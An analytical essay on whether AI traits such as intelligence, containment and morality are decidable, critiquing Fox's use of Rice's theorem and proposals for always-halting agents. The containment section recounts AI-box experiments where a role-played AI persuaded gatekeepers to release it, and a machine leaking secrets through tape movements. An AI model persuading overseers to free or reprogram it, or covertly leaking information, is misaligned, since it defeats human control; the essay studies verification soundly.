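People will want an intelligent machine to have several traits, so it also matters whether a combination of traits is decidable. Fox's Proposition 6 covers lists in which every trait is non-trivial and semantic, joined by "and" or "or". If $M$ has both $T_1$ and $T_2$, every machine in $[M]$ has both, because each trait is semantic. The same reasoning works for "or". The combined trait is therefore semantic, so by Theorem 3 it is undecidable unless it is trivial.

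The exception for trivial combinations is necessary. "Outputs the word *fire* on some input" and "never outputs the word *fire*" are both undecidable. But no machine has both traits, so a procedure that always answers "no" decides the "and" combination. Every machine has one or the other, so a procedure that always answers "yes" decides the "or" combination.

Some syntactic traits are almost semantic. Suppose that $T$ contains every machine that doubles its input, together with one particular machine $E$ that squares its input. Fox divides such a trait into two parts:

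- The semantic part, $\mathrm{sem}(T)$, contains each machine $M$ whose entire class $[M]$ lies inside $T$. Here it is the set of all doubling machines.
- The syntactic part, $\mathrm{syn}(T)$, contains the remaining members of $T$. Here it is just $E$, because the other squaring machines are not in $T$.

According to Theorem 8, a trait is undecidable if its semantic part is non-empty and its syntactic part is finite and non-empty. To see why in the example, suppose a procedure *D* could decide $T$. To find out whether a machine doubles its input, we would first compare its table with that of $E$. If they matched, the answer would be "no", and otherwise we would return *D*'s answer. This would decide which machines double their input, which Theorem 3 rules out. The same method works for any finite number of exceptions, because an algorithm can check a finite list.

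A decidable syntactic trait with a non-empty semantic part must therefore have an infinite syntactic part. Theorem 8 is quite narrow, though. If we take all the doubling machines and remove one instead of adding one, no machine class lies entirely inside the trait. The semantic part is then empty and the theorem doesn't apply, even though nearly the same argument would prove this trait undecidable too.

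### Limits on running time

The most important syntactic traits in Fox's argument involve computational resources. Fox defines a resource by two axioms that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967. A resource measure assigns a value to each pair of a machine and an input. The value must be defined exactly when the machine halts on that input, and an algorithm must be able to check, for any number $n$, whether the value is exactly $n$. Running time satisfies both axioms, since we can run the machine for $n$ steps and see whether it halts on the last one. Program length fails the first axiom, because a program has a length even if it never halts.

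A trait is time-bounded if there is a single computable function $t$ such that every machine with the trait halts within $t(n)$ steps on any input of length $n$. The function can grow arbitrarily fast, as long as an algorithm can compute its value for every $n$.

According to Proposition 9, every non-trivial time-bounded trait is syntactic. For example, suppose two programs double a binary number. The fast one moves to the end of the number and writes a 0, which takes about $n + 2$ steps for a number with $n$ digits. The slow one moves back and forth a million times before doing the same thing. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one has the trait "halts within $2n + 100$ steps on every input of length $n$". The slow one exceeds the limit of 102 steps on a one-digit number.

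A higher limit would make no difference. For any function $t$ and any machine $M$ with the trait, we can write a machine that idles for $t(1) + 1$ steps and then does what $M$ does. It computes the same function as $M$ but exceeds the limit on every input of length 1. So $[M]$ always contains a machine without the trait.

Fox proves the proposition for any "discriminating" resource, meaning that for every machine there is another that computes the same function and uses more of the resource on every input. Memory is another such resource. Fox's remark that a trait is time-bounded if and only if it is bounded in memory is wrong for some infinite traits. For each whole number $k$, there is a machine that moves back and forth between two squares $k$ times and then halts. These machines all use the same small amount of tape, but no single limit covers all their running times. The proof of Proposition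 9 does not depend on this remark.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

Theorems 3 and 8 and Propositions 6 and 9 are mathematical results. Applying them to AI requires further claims about what intelligence and morality are, and Fox presents the most important of these claims as conjectures.

Fox first argues that intelligence is a non-trivial trait. Few people would call a pocket calculator intelligent, so not every Turing machine has it. Some machines do have it, unless only living things can be intelligent, a view Fox rejects.

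To show that speed matters, Fox imagines that the ChatGPT released in November 2022 had taken a year to answer each question. However impressive its answers, the delay would plausibly affect people's judgment of its intelligence. Conjecture 1 is that intelligence is time-bounded. If it is true, intelligence is a syntactic trait by Proposition 9, so Theorem 3 does not apply to it and the inference that Alfonseca and colleagues drew from Rice's theorem is invalid.

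Conjecture 1 is much stronger than the example requires. Intelligence is syntactic if even one intelligent machine computes the same function as a slower machine that is not intelligent, such as a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer. The conjecture adds that a single time limit applies to all intelligent machines on all inputs, which is hard to believe. Someone could ask an intelligent machine to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture until it found one. If the machine searched forever, it would violate every time limit, but it would not seem stupid.

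Fox uses Nick Bostrom's argument that every intelligent machine is universal as another reason to think that not all machines are intelligent. But a universal machine must be able to simulate machines that run for ever, so it never halts on some inputs, and no time-bounded trait can include it. If Bostrom and Conjecture 1 were both right, there could be no intelligent machines. Fox could avoid this by giving up the conjecture and relying on the slow twin alone.

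Not everyone would accept the slow twin argument either. Someone who judges intelligence only by the quality of the answers might say that the year-long ChatGPT was as intelligent as the real one but much less useful. On that view intelligence could be semantic, and Theorem 3 would then make it undecidable. Fox places this disagreement within an old philosophical dispute about whether behaviour is enough. In John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, a program converses fluently in Chinese, and the question is whether it understands what it says. If understanding depends on how the program produces its answers, and intelligence requires understanding, intelligence may be syntactic for a reason unrelated to speed.

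The case for a time limit is stronger for superintelligence, which Fox defines as far surpassing every human in every intellectual activity. One such activity is bullet chess, which gives each player about a minute for the whole game. A machine that needed a year for each move could not outperform anyone at it. Conjecture 3 is that superintelligence is time-bounded, and Fox is more confident of it than of Conjecture 1. This makes sense, because any time limit on intelligent machines also applies to superintelligent ones. But bullet chess shows only that a superintelligence must be fast at some tasks, not that it must finish every task.

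Fox suggests that a more precise definition might one day let someone use Theorem 8 to prove intelligence undecidable. If the argument about speed is right, this cannot work. Theorem 8 requires a non-empty semantic part, so at least one machine class would have to consist entirely of intelligent machines. But we can pad any machine until it takes a year over each answer. Every class that contains an intelligent machine therefore also contains one too slow to be intelligent, so the semantic part is empty.

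### Containment

Fox calls a machine contained if it does not leak classified information, meaning anything that people want to keep from other agents because it could be used to harm humanity. The machine must never output classified information or anything that implies it, and it must not leak such information during its computation.

The condition on outputs is semantic, since machines that compute the same function give the same outputs. The condition on the computation is not. Take any contained machine $M$, and construct a machine $N$ that works as follows:

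1. $N$ moves to an empty part of its tape and writes down a classified string.
2. It erases the string.
3. It simulates $M$ on the original input and returns the result.

$N$ computes the same function as $M$ and never outputs the secret, but anyone watching its tape could read the secret before $N$ erased it. A machine could also leak a secret without writing it down, by moving its head left and right to spell out the string in binary. Containment in Fox's sense is therefore syntactic. Fox only suspects this, but it follows directly from the definition, provided that at least one contained machine exists. The definition itself is open to doubt, because a secret that is written and then erased has not reached anyone if nobody can see the tape.

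The same example shows that Theorem 8 does not help with containment. Every machine class has a member that writes down a secret and then erases it, so no class consists entirely of contained machines.

An observer who can see the tape could reasonably regard the secret as part of what the machine does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that every non-trivial rule about a program's visible actions is undecidable, even though programs that compute the same function may act differently along the way. The visible actions in that model are performing a forbidden operation, publishing a value and returning an answer. The theorem would therefore cover the erased secret if writing to an observed tape counted as publishing. Containment falls outside Theorem 3 by Fox's argument, but a close relative of Rice's theorem may still apply to it.

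Fox expects containment to turn out to be undecidable, for what the paper calls experimental reasons. In five experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that tried, over a chat interface, to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and he succeeded three times. An intelligent machine might likewise use harmless information to talk someone into reprogramming it so that it was no longer contained. This is a reason to doubt that containment would last, but it is not evidence about decidability, which depends on whether an algorithm could predict such an outcome for every machine.

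### Morality

Fox defines moral machines in a similar way. Their outputs must lead to morally responsible actions, and they must compute those outputs responsibly. A machine that made perfect decisions but needed a data centre the size of the Earth would fail the second requirement.

How long a program takes to decide also matters. Fox imagines an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between three options. It can continue over a 400-metre bluff, stop by hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, or stop by colliding head-on with a car full of elderly people at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If the program takes too long, the bus goes over the bluff, which Fox considers the worst outcome. So a program might eventually output the best choice and still be responsible for the worst outcome, which a faster program computing the same function would avoid.

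Fox anticipates the objection that people would not call a human driver immoral for failing to react within a second. Fox replies that a machine would deserve the label "not moral" if it deliberated for too long in almost every morally important situation, because it would then almost always fail to act. Conjecture 2 is that morality is time-bounded, which would make it syntactic by Proposition 9.

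The reply weakens the case for the conjecture. If only habitual slowness disqualifies a machine, a moral machine may occasionally take far too long, or even never finish, whereas a time-bounded trait allows no exceptions on any input. A hopelessly slow twin of a moral machine is enough to make it plausible that morality is syntactic, but, as with intelligence, the example doesn't make it plausible that the trait is time-bounded.

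Fox must also assume that some machine is moral. Human moral views might conflict so badly that no machine could satisfy them, in which case a procedure that rejected every machine would always be correct. Fox follows the philosopher Derek Leben, who argues that we should judge moral theories partly by how well they promote cooperation. If Leben is right, a moral machine could be one that looks for cooperative solutions among everyone affected by a decision.

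### All the desired traits together

Fox combines these traits into one, membership in the set DIM of "desired intelligent machines". A machine in DIM must be intelligent, contained, moral and superintelligent, and have any other traits people want. Fox assumes that at least one such machine is possible, and admits that this assumption rests on hope.

Conjecture 4 is that some discriminating resource, such as time, bounds DIM. It would follow from any one of Conjectures 1, 2 or 3, since a limit on all intelligent machines, for example, is also a limit on the desired ones. If Conjecture 4 holds, DIM is syntactic by Proposition 9, so Theorem 3 cannot show that it is undecidable.

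In a footnote, Fox makes the stronger claim that joining traits with "and" always gives a syntactic trait if at least one of them is syntactic. This is false. The earlier trait that consists of all doubling machines and the one squaring machine $E$ is syntactic, but the machines that have this trait and also double their input are just the doubling machines, which form a semantic trait. So the erased secret alone does not prove that DIM is syntactic. The argument about speed does prove it, if that argument is correct, because any desired machine has a twin that is too slow to be intelligent and therefore not desired.

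Fox shows only that if intelligence, containment and morality are syntactic, Rice's theorem does not settle whether they are decidable. Fox does not settle it either, since the paper gives no decision procedure for any of them and no proof that one exists. Fox accurately writes in the abstract that it is "not necessarily the case" that deciding such traits is logically impossible. The closing discussion goes further and suggests that no acceptable definition of DIM will be semantic, and that no version of Rice's theorem can therefore rule out a decision procedure. The first claim rests on the conjectures, and the second does not follow from Theorem 3, which is only one version of Rice's theorem.

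If all the desired traits turn out to be semantic, however, DIM is undecidable by Proposition 6. Fox concludes that a decision procedure is possible only if at least one requirement concerns how the machine computes, not just what it computes.

### Harm as a matter of output

As Fox reads them, Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as contained whenever its outputs are harmless. Fox agrees with them that containment is semantic and undecidable under this definition. They disagree about whether the definition leaves out something important.

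Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to alignment, arguing that "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) likewise treats alignment as a non-trivial property that no program can decide for arbitrary AI systems. But Gumbau Mezquita's contrast between what a system does and its source code omits the cases that matter most to Fox. The delay on the bus, for example, is something the system does, yet it does not change the function the system computes.

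Padding seems irrelevant to many kinds of harm. Suppose a machine outputs instructions for making a weapon. If we add a million idle steps at the beginning, it will output the same instructions slightly later, and they will be just as dangerous. Padding a machine that never outputs anything dangerous won't make it do so. Harm of this kind passes the test that intelligence fails, so it is semantic and Theorem 3 applies. Padding does matter when the harm comes from acting too late, as with the bus. Whether harm in general is semantic therefore depends partly on whether failing to act in time counts as harm.

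Fox's output-only definition has a gap. A Turing machine's function is undefined on any input where the machine runs forever. If a machine printed a secret and then looped forever, it would have no official output, and the definition would count it as contained. A real AI agent acts many times before it stops, if it stops at all. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) deals with this by treating a program as a function that maps each input to both an output and a record of the program's effects on the world. Two programs then count as equivalent only if their outputs and effects both match, and the paper applies Rice's theorem to rules about those effects.

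Fox's objection also does not affect the main 2021 result, because Alfonseca and colleagues proved it without using Rice's theorem. A decision procedure for Fox's stricter kind of containment would not answer the original question either. It might reject a machine for writing a secret on its tape and then erasing it, without telling us whether the machine would ever output a secret. That question, which concerns only outputs, is still about a non-trivial semantic trait, so Theorem 3 rules out a decision procedure for it.

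## Are traits that depend on how a machine computes easier to decide?

A question can lie outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable, so Fox's argument leaves open whether intelligence, containment and morality are decidable. Some questions about how a machine computes are easy to decide, such as whether it runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, an example from *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*. But that question concerns a single input and a fixed number of steps. A requirement on speed usually covers every input and allows more time for longer ones, and most requirements of that kind are undecidable.

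### A machine that is fast only if another never halts

Let $T$ be any Turing machine, started on a blank tape. From its table we can write a machine $M$ that does the following with an input $x$ of length $n$:

1. $M$ simulates $T$ for $n$ steps, keeping a copy of $x$.
2. If $T$ has not halted by then, $M$ returns $x$ at once.
3. If $T$ has halted, $M$ idles for $2^n$ steps and then returns $x$.

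$M$ always halts and returns its input unchanged, and only its speed depends on $T$. In $n$ steps $T$ can use only about $2n$ squares of tape, so $M$ can simulate each step of $T$ by crossing that stretch a few times. The first two stages together take on the order of $n^2$ steps, well under $n^3 + 1000$.

If $T$ never halts, $M$ therefore stays within $n^3 + 1000$ steps on every input. If $T$ halts after $k$ steps, $M$ idles on every input of length $k$ or more, and it exceeds the limit on those with at least 12 symbols ($2^{12}$ is 4,096, while $12^3 + 1000$ is 2,728). An algorithm that could determine which machines stay within this limit could also determine whether $T$ halts. No algorithm can do that for every $T$, even when $T$ starts on a blank tape, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.

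Keeping to the limit is a syntactic trait, since a machine that simply returns its input has it and a slow $M$ that computes the same function does not. Rice's theorem therefore does not cover this trait, but it is still undecidable. Knowing in advance that $M$ always halts, or even which function it computes, would not help an examiner.

An examiner can confirm that a machine breaks a stated time limit by finding an input on which it runs past the limit, but no algorithm can confirm compliance for every machine that stays within it. If the running time only has to be bounded by *some* polynomial, test runs cannot reveal a violation, because a large enough polynomial will fit any finite set of results. This requirement is also undecidable by the same construction, since $2^n$ eventually exceeds every polynomial.

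### Fox's proof of Proposition 4

The example of $M$ proves Fox's Proposition 4, that a non-trivial syntactic trait can be undecidable. The paper's own proof has a gap. Fox considers the trait "has $n$ states and halts on every input" and supposes, for contradiction, that it is decidable for every $n$. This gives a separate decision procedure for each $n$, but Fox assumes a single procedure that takes $n$ as an input, and uses it to solve the halting problem.

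That step does not follow, because there may be no algorithm that finds the right procedure for each $n$. For example, knowing the busy beaver number $S(n)$ would be enough to decide which $n$-state machines halt when started on a blank tape, but no algorithm computes $S(n)$ for every $n$.

If all machines use the same fixed set of tape symbols, Fox's example is decidable for every $n$. There are then only finitely many $n$-state machines, ignoring the names of the states, and a finite list of correct answers is a decision procedure even if nobody knows what is on the list. Fox's definition lets the set of symbols vary from machine to machine, so the trait may still be undecidable, but showing this would require a different proof.

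Another mistake in the argument is to equate halting on every input with halting on one particular input. This mistake is easier to fix, because we can modify a machine to ignore the input it is given and always run on that particular one.

### Which time limits can an algorithm check?

Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, found the growth rate at which time limits become undecidable for one-tape machines, the kind Fox uses. No algorithm can tell which machines keep to a limit that grows at least as fast as $n \log n$ and always allows at least $n + 1$ steps on an input of length $n$. An algorithm can do this for limits that grow more slowly than $n \log n$, apart from some artificial ones that are themselves hard to compute with.

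The threshold arises because it is hard to keep time on a single tape. Gajser's counterpart of $M$ uses its input as a clock. It turns the input into a row of marks, and each time it sweeps across the row it erases, say, nine out of every ten that remain. After about $\log n$ sweeps no marks are left, and each sweep takes about $n$ steps, so the clock runs for about $n \log n$ steps. During every two sweeps, the machine also simulates a step or two of $T$. If $T$ halts before the marks run out, the machine loops forever. A longer input makes the clock run longer, so if $T$ ever halts, the machine loops on some input.

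A machine that runs in less time than this does not have enough time to run such a clock. To show this, Gajser considers the boundary between two neighbouring squares and lists the machine's state each time it crosses. This list, called a crossing sequence, contains all the information that the machine carries from one side to the other. For a machine below the threshold, these sequences have a maximum length, so only finitely many are possible. On a long enough input, the same sequence must appear at two boundaries, and we can cut out the squares between them without changing what the machine does on the rest of the tape. Testing the machine on short inputs is therefore enough.

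The "short" inputs that the algorithm tries can still be very long. A machine with 10 states that crosses each boundary at most 10 times has 11,111,111,111 possible crossing sequences, and the algorithm tries every input up to that many symbols long. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (Gajser, 2013) also covers machines that may have a choice of next steps. For these, the time needed to check the limit $100n + 1$ grows at least as fast as roughly the 25th power of the number of states.

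The machines that pass such a check are also weak. Gajser shows that any one-tape machine below the threshold runs in linear time and can recognise only the patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory could. For example, it could not tell whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match.

A machine with more than one tape can keep time on one while simulating $T$ on another. As a result, no algorithm can check whether such machines obey a limit that allows at least $n + 1$ steps for every input length $n$, even if the limit is below $n \log n$. An algorithm can check only limits too short for the machine to read all of some inputs, such as a limit of five steps.

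### Applying the construction to Fox's traits

These results concern whether a machine keeps to a time limit. Under Fox's Conjecture 1, all intelligent machines keep to some limit $t$. That alone doesn't make intelligence undecidable, because a decidable trait can belong only to machines that also have an undecidable one. But a small change to the construction shows that intelligence is probably undecidable if the conjecture is true.

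Suppose $G$ is an intelligent machine. For any $T$, we can write a machine that simulates $T$ for $n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the question. If $T$ has not halted by then, the machine answers as $G$ would. If $T$ has halted, the machine idles for more than $t(n)$ steps before giving the same answer.

If $T$ halts, the new machine breaks the limit on every long question, so by Conjecture 1 it is not intelligent. If $T$ never halts, the new machine is $G$ with a short delay. A decision procedure for intelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, provided that $G$ always remains intelligent despite the delay. This seems safe to assume, because for a question of a few thousand characters the delay is a few thousand simulated steps, which an ordinary computer can run in far less than a second. The assumption also needs to hold for only one intelligent machine, so we can choose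 a $G$ that is well within the limit.

Conjecture 1 applies a time limit to questions of every length, which is open to objection. $T$ might halt only after $10^{100}$ steps, and the new machine would then be slow only on questions with at least $10^{100}$ characters. Nobody could ever ask such a question, so it would be odd to call the machine unintelligent for that. But if only questions up to some fixed length mattered, an examiner could in principle try them all, and the construction would prove nothing.

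The same argument applies to superintelligence and morality. It works even under the weaker view in Fox's reply about the bus, that a machine is "not moral" only if it is too slow in almost every morally important situation. If $T$ halts, the new machine is too slow on all but finitely many inputs.

Containment does not need a time limit. Given a contained machine $G$, we can build a new machine that simulates $T$ for $n$ steps and then does what $G$ does. If $T$ halts within those steps, the new machine also writes a secret on its tape and erases it. If watching the simulation of $T$ reveals nothing classified, the new machine is contained in Fox's sense if and only if $T$ never halts. This construction is a better reason to expect containment to be undecidable than the experiments Fox cites.

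### Extending Rice's theorem to running time

Other researchers have looked for general theorems that avoid the need to construct a new machine for each trait. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, describe how Andrea Asperti extended Rice's theorem to running time in 2008. Asperti treated two programs as equivalent if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate, so that on long inputs neither takes more than a fixed multiple of the other's time. Under the extended theorem, a non-trivial trait is undecidable if equivalent programs either all have it or all lack it. For example, the running time of insertion sort grows like $n^2$ and that of merge sort like $n \log n$, and no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a sorting program whose running time grows like merge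 sort's.

Baldan and colleagues prove a more general version with an argument much like the one for the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a procedure *D* decides the trait, and choose a program *A* that has it and a program *B* that lacks it.
2. Write a program that applies *D* to its own code. If *D* answers "yes", the program imitates *B*, and if *D* answers "no", it imitates *A*.
3. Either way, *D* is wrong about this program.

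A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. When the trait is running time, the imitation must also preserve the rate of growth, so it needs an interpreter that can run any program without changing that rate. According to Baldan and colleagues, one-tape machines have such an interpreter, but machines with several tapes seem not to.

Asperti's theorem would cover a trait such as "gives good answers in polynomial time", but no trait that is time-bounded in Fox's sense. Adding a fixed delay to a program doesn't change how fast its running time grows, so a ChatGPT that takes an extra year over every answer counts as equivalent to the real one under the theorem. But a long enough delay makes a program exceed any time limit. So if a machine has a time-bounded trait, some program that counts as equivalent to it lacks that trait.

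Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen later relaxed the condition. As Baldan and colleagues state their theorem, a trait is undecidable if it includes every program in one equivalence class and no program in another. Programs within any other class may differ in whether they have the trait. If equivalence means computing the same function, the theorem covers many traits that Fox's Theorem 8 does not, since Theorem 8 covers only traits with a finite syntactic part. One example is the trait that belongs only to machines that double their input and to squaring machines with an even number of states. Its syntactic part is infinite, so Theorem 8 does not apply. But it includes every doubling machine and no cubing machine, so it is undecidable by Moyen and Simonsen's theorem.

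Both theorems require every machine in at least one class to have the trait. When each class consists of machines that compute the same function, padding makes this impossible for any time-bounded trait, not just intelligence, so Theorem 8 can never apply to such a trait. Fox's proof of Proposition 9 contains this argument, but Fox draws only the weaker conclusion that the trait is syntactic. The paper still suggests that Theorem 8 might one day be used to prove morality undecidable, but the theorem can't apply if morality is time-bounded, as Fox conjectures.

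The general theorem also limits sound verifiers. Baldan and colleagues show that if a verifier always finishes and approves only programs whose running time grows at least as fast as $n^3$, it must fail to approve some programs that take exponential time. By the same reasoning, a sound verifier for programs whose running time grows no faster than $n \log n$ must fail to approve some that run in constant time. So when such a verifier doesn't approve a program, we can't infer anything for certain about the program's speed.

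### Programs with a built-in step counter

A developer can avoid this problem by writing the program in a form that makes its speed obvious. The developer chooses a limit that is easy to compute, such as $n^3 + 1000$, and puts any program *P* inside a fixed wrapper. The wrapper calculates the limit for the current input and runs *P* one step at a time, counting the steps. If *P* finishes within the limit, the wrapper returns *P*'s answer. Otherwise, it stops *P* and returns a default answer.

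Every program in this form halts within a known limit, slightly higher than the original because counting also takes time. An examiner can recognise such a program just by comparing its code with the standard wrapper, without analysing *P*. Having the wrapper is therefore a time-bounded and decidable trait. The construction used for intelligence does not apply to this trait, because a program that simulates $T$ before it starts the wrapper no longer has the required form.

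The restriction excludes many programs, but a permitted program can still compute any function that a fast program can. If *P* already keeps to the limit, the counter never runs out, so the wrapped program computes the same function as *P*. A certifier can therefore require developers to submit programs with a step counter, instead of working out which programs are fast. If a developer submitted the machine $M$, the certifier would ask for a wrapped version without needing to know whether $T$ halts.

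If the program that controls Fox's bus runs out of time and returns nothing, the bus goes over the bluff. The designers would therefore have to choose a default manoeuvre in advance. They would also have to set the limit in seconds on the actual hardware, not just in steps.

A step counter also makes some questions about a program's output decidable. We can find out what a wrapped program returns on the input 5 by running it, since it is certain to stop. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) identifies all the properties of functions that become decidable when programs come in a restricted form that guarantees halting. Some of these properties depend on infinitely many outputs. For example, suppose we number all the programs of the restricted form 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ask whether, for every $n$, one of the first $n$ programs gives the same outputs as ours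 on the first $n$ inputs. If ours is program 500, the condition holds whenever $n$ is at least 500, because our program is then one of the first $n$. That leaves 499 cases to check, and each check finishes because all the programs halt.

Few people would want to know that about an AI system, and many simpler questions remain undecidable. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) considers a large class of functions that we can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Even for this class, no algorithm can always tell whether a function ever gives the same output for two different inputs. A step counter would not help the robot in Englert and colleagues' railway example either, because the software in that example already keeps to a time limit.

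## Do the limits disappear for machines that always halt or have finite memory?

The halting problem concerns machines that have unlimited memory and may run forever, but every real computer has finite memory, and many AI models do a fixed amount of work for each answer. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build AI systems that must halt, because it is then decidable whether such a system is aligned. It is decidable only if there is also a limit on the inputs that the system can receive, and even then an exact check may take far too long.

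### Building systems that must halt

Melo and colleagues assume they already have a judge, a program $J(i, o)$ that returns TRUE if $o$ is an acceptable output for the input $i$, and FALSE otherwise. They set aside the hard problem of writing a good judge. A system is aligned if $J$ returns TRUE for its output on every input. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned in this sense.

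Their example of a decidable case is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic with stored values. The network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, an examiner can run the network on all $2^L$ possible inputs and show every output to the judge. Melo and colleagues call the problem "decidable, though intractable". They also suggest having the judge screen each output while the system is in use, which takes less computation.

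A machine that always halts can still run for ever if another program keeps restarting it. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program around it runs the network repeatedly until it produces a token that means "end". The network may never produce that token, so operators cut the answer off after a fixed number of tokens. An AI agent adds an outer loop, in which the model's answer triggers an action, such as a web search, and the result becomes part of the next input. Without a limit on the outer loop, the agent may run for ever even though every answer is finite. The journal version of the 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* adds the example of researchers who make models reason for longer by suppressing the token that would end the reasoning and inserting the word "Wait".

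Melo and colleagues propose a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, a hidden parameter inside the model could change with every step until it forced the model into a final state that no input could change. They would allow several final states, perhaps about $2^5$, as long as human specialists could examine each one. But examining the final states covers only the end of a run, so it would miss an agent that did harm on its third step and then settled into a harmless final state.

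The journal version also proposes a utility function that rewards the system for stopping:

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t).$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching the state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a cost that rises with the running time $t$ and eventually exceeds every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say that this guarantees halting, but it only makes stopping the better choice for a system that maximises $U$. The guarantee therefore assumes an answer to the question they set out to make decidable, which is whether a trained system maximises the function its designers wrote down. A counter outside the model does not need this assumption, because it stops the agent whatever the model computes.

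### Why halting is not enough

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts may still be misaligned, but they claim that making halting decidable "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties", including alignment. This is false for programs that accept inputs of any length, and the railway software of Englert and colleagues is a counterexample. A similar program $B$ can count the $n$ symbols of its input, simulate a Turing machine $T$ for $n$ steps from a blank tape, and then output something harmful if $T$ has halted and "hello" otherwise. $B$ always halts, but it is aligned if and only if $T$ never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is aligned.

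*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* proves exactly when it is undecidable whether a program from a large class of always-halting programs can produce a rejected output. Suppose one fixed function determines which inputs a program can receive, and another accepts or rejects its outputs. The question is undecidable if and only if there are infinitely many permitted inputs and the second function accepts some outputs and rejects others. If there are finitely many permitted inputs, an examiner can try them all, and if every output gets the same verdict, the answer doesn't depend on what the program computes.

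The limit on inputs also has to be explicit. According to the same paper, no algorithm can always tell from a function's code whether the function produces finitely many different values. An examiner therefore cannot rely on working out whether a developer's input filter leaves a finite set of inputs. The examiner's task is much easier if the developer cuts off every prompt after 1,000 tokens.

A guarantee of halting still helps. A program that might run for ever can fail the judge's test by never answering, and no finite run can confirm that it never will. If the program always halts, an examiner can try the inputs in order and will eventually find any that leads to a bad output. This makes misalignment semi-decidable, but not alignment.

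For always-halting programs, reading the code adds less to what a general test can decide than one might expect. Hoyrup considers classes of such programs that an algorithm can list as number 1, number 2 and so on. If a test can decide a property of the function a program computes by reading its code, another test can decide it by running the program on inputs of the test's choice, provided the test also has an upper limit on the program's number. Reading the code may still be much faster, since the result doesn't cover speed.

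### Agents that take their input a piece at a time

The step counter in the previous section allowed more time for longer inputs, so $B$ could include one and still be a problem. The counter Melo and colleagues have in mind instead stops the agent after a fixed total number of steps. If an agent reads at most one symbol per step and always stops within 10,000 steps, it never reads more than 10,000 symbols. That leaves only finitely many inputs to try, so alignment is decidable.

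A weaker guarantee is enough for an agent that receives observations one at a time from a finite set. The agent only has to halt on every possible sequence of observations, including endless ones. Its possible histories form a tree that branches at each observation. If this tree were infinite, at least one of its first branches would lead to infinitely many histories, as would at least one of the branches after that, and so on. Following those branches would give a run that never ends, which contradicts the guarantee. The tree is therefore finite, and an examiner can search all of it without knowing its size in advance.

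$B$ does not meet this condition. It must reach the end of its input before doing anything else, so it would count forever if the input never ended. The proposal to build agents that must halt therefore works if they are guaranteed to halt even on endless input, but not if the guarantee covers only finite inputs.

### How many inputs are there?

Suppose that a language model has 50,000 possible tokens and that each prompt has 1,000 positions. The number of possible prompts is

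$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699},$$

which corresponds to an $L$ of about 15,610 bits. If a billion computers had each tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested only about $4 \times 10^{35}$ of them.

Melo and colleagues suggest limits of around $2^{80}$ (about $10^{24}$), rather than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, the number of possible states of one megabit of memory. A computer performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about two weeks for $2^{80}$ operations. Even if each test took only one operation, $2^{80}$ operations would be enough to test every five-token prompt but not every six-token prompt.

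The numbers are even larger for systems in use. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an exact check would have to cover every possible series of random choices as well as every prompt. A step counter makes the number of cases finite, but an agent that reads 1,000 tokens before each of 100 actions can still receive about $10^{469{,}897}$ different input sequences.

A system can be easy to check even if it has a huge number of possible inputs. A program that ignores its prompt and always prints "hello" also has $10^{4{,}699}$ possible prompts, but anyone who reads its code can see that it is harmless. Trying every prompt is infeasible, so a general method of checking would have to be faster, and the number of prompts doesn't determine whether such a method exists.

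### Can a verifier be faster than running the program?

Suppose that every program may run for up to $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of its code in symbols. No general verifier can always predict the result of a single run in half that time. The proof adds a time limit to the usual argument about halting. A program that calls such a verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts needs only a few more steps than the verifier, so it still finishes within $2^n$ steps and makes the prediction wrong. (If the program is very short, adding unused code raises the limit.) The general result is called the time hierarchy theorem, and it does not depend on any unproved assumption. It concerns the hardest cases, and many programs are easy to predict, such as one that idles for $2^n$ steps and then prints today's date.

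This limit is fairly mild for AI systems. If a model takes ten seconds to answer a prompt, an examiner can run a copy and learn the answer in about ten seconds. Searching through all the prompts for one that leads to harm takes much longer.

Nobody knows whether a general method can make that search fast, which is a form of the question whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If a program runs in polynomial time, the question "Does it do harm on some input of $L$ bits?" is in NP, because an examiner can check a proposed harmful input by running the program on it.

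We can put every other problem in NP in this form by writing a program that reads a proposed solution and does harm if the solution is correct. Finding a harmful input then means solving the problem, so a polynomial-time method for finding harmful inputs exists if and only if P = NP.

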